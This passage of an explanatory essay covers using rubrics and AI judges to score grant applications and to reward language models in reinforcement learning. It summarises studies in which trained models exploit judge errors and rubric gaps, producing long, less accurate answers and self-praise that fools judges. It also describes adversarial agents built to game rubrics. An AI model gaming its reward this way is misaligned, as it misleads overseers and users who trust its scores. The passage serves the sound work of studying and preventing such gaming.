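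| Ignores irrelevant edits | 30 pairs in which only the prose or layout changed | An item verdict changes in no more than 2 |
| Notices relevant edits | 30 pairs in which one important fact changed | The right item changes in at least 27 |
| Gives the same answer twice | All 120, run again | No application moves between rejected and passed on |

The first check is the strictest because nobody will look again at an application that the judge rejects, whereas a person will catch a weak one that gets through. In the patch study, 3 of the 52 rejected patches were valid. At the same rate, a funder whose judge rejected 400 applications would lose about 23 good ones. Even a perfect result on 60 good applications leaves some doubt, because a judge that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good applications would still pass all 60 about 4.6 per cent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A foundation that wants more certainty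 needs more test cases or a lower threshold for passing applications on.

If the judge fails a check, the officer goes back to sorting disagreements. She can't reuse the 120 applications, because she will have revised the rubric to fit them, which is a good reason to hold back more than one set. She should also repeat the test when the model behind the judge changes, when she changes an important item, and when the foundation starts a programme unlike its earlier ones.

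Some cases should stay with her even if the judge passes every check:

- **Applications near the funding line.** Small errors decide these, and so do conflicts between criteria that the rules leave open.
- **Applications unlike anything in the test.** The test says nothing about how the judge handles them, and "la Caixa" nearly lost a good proposal this way.
- **Applications with an essential item that the judge could not assess,** or that narrowly miss a minimum requirement.
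- **Types of application that she and her colleague still disagreed about after discussion.** No rubric can give the right answer until the foundation decides what it is.
- **Items that failed the edit tests.** If the judge does not notice when residents drop out of the planning, a person has to read for that.
- **Appeals.** An applicant who disputes a rejection should get a new reading from someone who has not seen the judge's score.

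She should also read a random sample of the rejected applications in every round, perhaps one in ten. A colleague can mix them with applications that got through so that she doesn't know which ones the judge rejected. If she would have funded a rejected application, she should sort the disagreement by cause as before and have the judge rescore the rest of the round before any rejection letters go out.

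## Using the criteria as a reward in training

The officer's rubric, so far used only to score other people's work, could also help produce new work. Suppose the foundation wants to offer small community groups a model that drafts project plans, and trains it to write plans that score well on the rubric. Flaws in the rubric then matter more, because the model generates thousands of plans during training, and the training reinforces whatever habits score well.

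### From verdicts to an update

Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving each of its outputs a number, called a reward, and making outputs with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and coding, a program can often calculate the reward by checking the answer. A rubric can provide the reward when a task has no checkable answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists three main attractions of using rubrics: people can see which criteria produced a score, they can control which qualities earn a reward, and AI can write and refine the criteria as the model in training improves.

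One round of training has five steps:

1. The model receives a prompt, such as a community group's notes about its broken wells.
2. It writes several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16.
3. An AI judge decides whether each response meets each criterion.
4. A program combines these verdicts into one reward per response.
5. The training algorithm compares the responses with one another. It makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

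The usual reward is a normalised weighted sum:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here cⱼ is 1 if the judge credits criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so long and short rubrics are comparable. In the most common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the size of the update depends on each response's advantage:

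Advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose the model writes four plans for the wells, and the rubric has four items with the weights shown.

| Plan | Names who will do repairs (1.0) | Budgets for spare parts (1.0) | Gives a timetable (0.7) | Describes the district (0.3) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | +1.41 |
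| B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.67 | 0 |
| D | No | No | Yes | Yes | 0.33 | −1.41 |

Plans B and C tie, although plan B provides nobody to repair the pumps. Its timetable and description of the district make up for the missing mechanics.

### Where the rubrics come from

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. They had a language model write a rubric for each prompt from a reference answer and label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a mistake to avoid. For a prompt about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the most heavily weighted criteria require the right formula and a dose of about 150 milliequivalents over four hours, both taken from the reference answer.

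Other reference answers offered less guidance. One is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene, so most of its seven-item rubric came from the model rather than an expert. One item rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the model copied from the question.

Gunjal and colleagues combined the verdicts in two ways. Explicit aggregation uses the weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall. Compared with models trained on ratings given without a rubric, models trained this way scored up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench and 7 per cent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult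 multiple-choice science questions.

The HealthBench gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini provided the rewards in training and also graded the final answers. A model that had learned to exploit this judge's mistakes would score higher without answering better. The smaller gain on multiple-choice questions is more convincing because those questions have fixed answers.

In another experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

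| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Ratings without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics matched human ones only when the AI was given a reference answer, so the experts still supplied much of the standard. If the officer wants a model to write rubrics for her, she should first write some good plans for it to work from.

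The weights mattered little here too. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model may struggle to write useful pitfalls because it has to anticipate the trained model's most important mistakes.

### Why training makes a missing criterion worse

In the earlier example, a rubric that omitted only community support correlated at 0.87 with what the foundation wants, but that figure assumes the four aspects of an application vary independently. They may stop varying independently once a model trains on the score, because effort spent on community support earns no points and leaves less effort for the aspects that do.

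In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in workers' pay, where an employer can measure some tasks but not others. When workers have limited time to divide between the tasks, stronger rewards for the measured ones draw effort away from the rest. For example, teachers paid by test scores may spend less time teaching curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better with weak incentives, or a fixed wage, when an important task is hard to measure.

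Suppose a village group has 100 hours to prepare a project, and the foundation's model plans how to divide them among need, feasibility, record and community support. The value of each aspect is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours help most. The project's real value is the sum of all four, but the rubric leaves out community support.

| Hours on community support | Hours on each other aspect | Rubric score | Real value |
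|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| 16 | 28 | 15.9 | 19.9 |
| 4 | 32 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| 1 | 33 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 33.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |

The score rises at every step while the real value falls. Taking the first nine hours from community support barely lowers the real value, but taking the last hour adds 0.1 to the score and removes 0.9 from the value. Stopping early would therefore avoid most of the loss.

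Contamination makes the result worse. If the rubric also rewards polished prose, the plan with the highest score puts 25 hours into polish and none into community support. The score rises from 15 to 20, while the real value falls from 20 to 15.

Training on an incomplete rubric can still be worthwhile if the model performs badly to begin with. Suppose the untrained model wastes 40 of the 100 hours and divides the rest equally among the four aspects. Training on the incomplete rubric would then raise the project's real value from 15.5 to 17.3, even though community support would disappear.

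Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave a general version of this argument in 2020, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Their model has four main conditions:

- The principal values several attributes and always prefers more of each.
- The reward depends on only some of them.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- The AI keeps raising the reward for as long as it can.

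If this process settles, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its lowest possible level. The principal's loss depends on how much she values those attributes. In the example above, the values of the four aspects are added together, so a project without community support still has some value. If they were multiplied instead, such a project would be worthless, like the clinic that hardly anyone visited.

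Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered two remedies. In one, the AI leaves the attributes missing from the reward unchanged, which is hard to do when nobody has identified them. In the other, the principal keeps revising the reward as the AI works, which requires the principal's attention during training.

### What happened with a weak judge and a strong one

A trained model can exploit the judge's mistakes as well as gaps in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the two. They trained a small model on medical or scientific prompts, with either a weak or a strong judge providing the rewards. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 per cent of medical verdicts and 76 per cent of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92 per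 cent of verdicts in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues identified the criteria that the training judge had started crediting since the previous check. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the new credits had a total weight of 10 and the panel unanimously rejected criteria with a total weight of 4, the share would be 40 per cent.

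| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

By the end of the medical training with the weak judge, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was false by the panel's standard. This share covers only new credit, not the whole score. With the strong judge, the share stayed low and did not trend upward. Models two and four times larger, trained on medicine with the weak judge, showed almost the same rise.

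This is contamination, because the score includes mistakes by the judge that are unrelated to good medical advice. Training increases the contamination by rewarding whatever produces those mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 53,447 false credits. In 36 per cent, the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35 per cent, the judge credited something the response had only implied or had not adequately supported, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The first group is another reason for the officer to put only one requirement in each item.

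Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested for false credit more directly. They took 1,000 responses that had received credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything that earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. To address this, they have the judge score whether the criterion is satisfied, whether the response contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest of the three scores determines the credit.

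Models trained with Fan and Yoon's full system gained 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions. The system also rewards a response when a second model can use it to answer factual questions, so the stricter credit rule may account for only part of the gain.

### What the strong judge could not fix

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the original model with the one trained under the strong judge. Leading models acting as judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the medical rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they worked without it. Training had improved the answers by the written criteria but apparently made them worse overall.

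The judges without the rubric rated several qualities from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its answers had become nearly three times as long.

The content of the rubrics plausibly explains this. In the sample that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, 90.2 per cent of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6 per cent went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid. After training, the model met 42.5 per cent of the first group, up from 27.6 per cent, and 49.6 per cent of the second, down slightly from 51.6 per cent. The problem is mainly deficiency, because the rubrics gave little or no weight to qualities that matter in medical advice.

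These results call for caution because Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting and did not test whether adding penalties would prevent the decline. The comparison without a rubric also included criteria, since the judges had instructions to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medicine, but it could have increased the preference for the original model.

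*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar decline with a different test. Researchers trained a small model on medical rubrics and graded its answers by physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer stated an emergency referral clearly. The score on these criteria, which the study calls appropriateness, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Coverage, the score on more detailed rubrics for each conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria.

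The researchers attribute the decline to the weighted sum rather than to missing criteria, because a model can miss the essential decision and make up the lost points with easy extras, as plan B did. To test this, they kept the wording of the criteria and changed only how they turned verdicts into a reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
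| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one rating for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers did not solve the problem, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that summing them was part of the cause. However, appropriateness still ended 17 points below the untrained model with one rating for the whole list, which involves no sum. Missing criteria could explain much of the remaining loss, although some probably came from the training judge's mistakes. The officer should look for missing criteria and change how she combines the ones she has.

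### Changing how the existing criteria count

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training and rewrites each group as one description. The model also adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit if it applies. As with the chains in JobBench, a group earns its combined weight only if every criterion in it holds.

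Suppose the officer groups repairs with spare parts, because a pump needs both, and groups the timetable with the description of the district. Plan C still scores 0.67, but Plan B loses all credit for the first group and falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The four plans now average 0.58, so training makes C more likely and B less likely.

Training with ProRubric produced scores of 36.8 for appropriateness and 35.0 for coverage, compared with 26.0 and 32.1 for the weighted sum. Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's, so the method reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5. Groups can also be too large. When all the criteria were in one group, about two-thirds of the sets of responses had the same reward for every response, which gave the algorithm nothing to learn from in those sets.

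In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left out a new random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. They scored all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. Their intuition, which they do not claim to have proved, is that a trick that satisfies one criterion stops earning points whenever that criterion is absent, while a response that is better on many criteria usually stays ahead.

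They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked progress on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The table compares keeping all the criteria with removing about half of them. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

| Test | Best score, no removal | Best score, half removed | Late average, no removal | Late average, half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
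| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Randomly removing criteria mostly slowed the later decline in scores. On ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions, scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without removal. The peak scores were similar, so a developer who checked progress with a stronger judge and stopped at the peak could get much of the same benefit. Removing 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none.

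Random removal works less well when a rubric contains near-duplicates. If it includes both "The goals are clear" and "The goals are easy to understand", and each is independently removed half the time, at least one remains 75 per cent of the time. The researchers got better results when they removed similar criteria together. But random removal cannot help with community support, because the full rubric doesn't include that criterion and so no reduced version can.

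### Finding missing criteria

Testing a rubric before training can reveal gaps. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent tries to write a bad answer that earns full marks, and a separate AI judge decides whether the answer has a serious defect. If it does, another agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses points, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

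One example is an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the name, so the answer got full marks until a revision added a check for the location.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where other people had already established which was better. Accuracy averaged 77.1 per cent with the revised rubrics, compared with 74.0 per cent for the next best method and 70.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. On one group of tests, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than additional ones. When the attacker described possible defects without writing a bad answer, accuracy was only 71.7 per cent.

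Training with the revised rubrics as a reward also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons, though many of the gains over the next best method were small. For one model, the length-adjusted win rate was 42.4 per cent with these rubrics, 42.2 per cent with the next best method and 40.0 per cent before training.

Other gaps in the rubric appear only after the model has changed. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, a language model compares responses from the model in training with responses from an earlier version. It then writes new criteria for differences that the rubric does not cover and removes duplicates. This could catch habits nobody had predicted, such as adding praise for a response's relevance to the response itself, which can fool a judge. Comparing eight pairs produces about eight new criteria for each prompt.

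According to the method's mathematical argument, if the rubric omits criteria that belong to the true reward, the resulting error in an update is at most the total weight of the missing criteria times a measure of how sensitive the model is to updates. The actual error may be smaller, but this limit explains why adding an important criterion helps more than adding several minor ones. Adding criteria that don't belong to the true reward contaminates the rubric.

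The results on AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to everyday requests, show how much length can affect them.

| Training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% |

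Human-written rubrics raised the win rate by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after adjustment for length. The new criteria raised it by 7.6 to 8.6 points before the adjustment and 2.4 to 3.5 points after it. They seem to have improved the responses in ways other than length, but by much less than the unadjusted gains.

### When the principal has to return

None of these methods involved consulting a principal during training. In the published versions, language models sorted the criteria, confirmed the defects and wrote the additions. A developer can run the methods this way, but the standard may move away from the principal's whenever a model makes a new value judgment.

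| Remedy | Can it supply a missing criterion? | What the officer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Better or stricter judge | No | Test it against her own verdicts, but leave the criteria alone |
| Random removal | No | Nothing |
| Groups that must hold together | Only through failure clauses | Approve the groups and clauses once, before training |
| Attack and repair | Yes, if the AI notices the gap | Confirm before training that each defect matters and approve the repair |
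| New criteria from pairs of responses | Yes, if the responses differ in the relevant way | Approve additions during training |

The last task could easily become unmanageable, because one pass through 1,500 prompts, at about eight criteria per prompt, would produce about 12,000 additions. The officer cannot read them all, but a colleague could group those that express the same idea and bring her one example from each group. She should reject any that reward a quality the foundation does not value, however often the model generates them.

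She can also check the result by comparing plans without seeing their scores or the rubric. At regular intervals, a colleague could show her pairs of plans for the same village, one from the model in training and one from an earlier version. The plans in each pair should be equally long so that length doesn't influence her choice, but this would hide any growth in length, so the colleague should track it separately. If she begins to prefer the earlier plans while the reward is still rising, the foundation should pause training and ask her what is worse about the newer ones.
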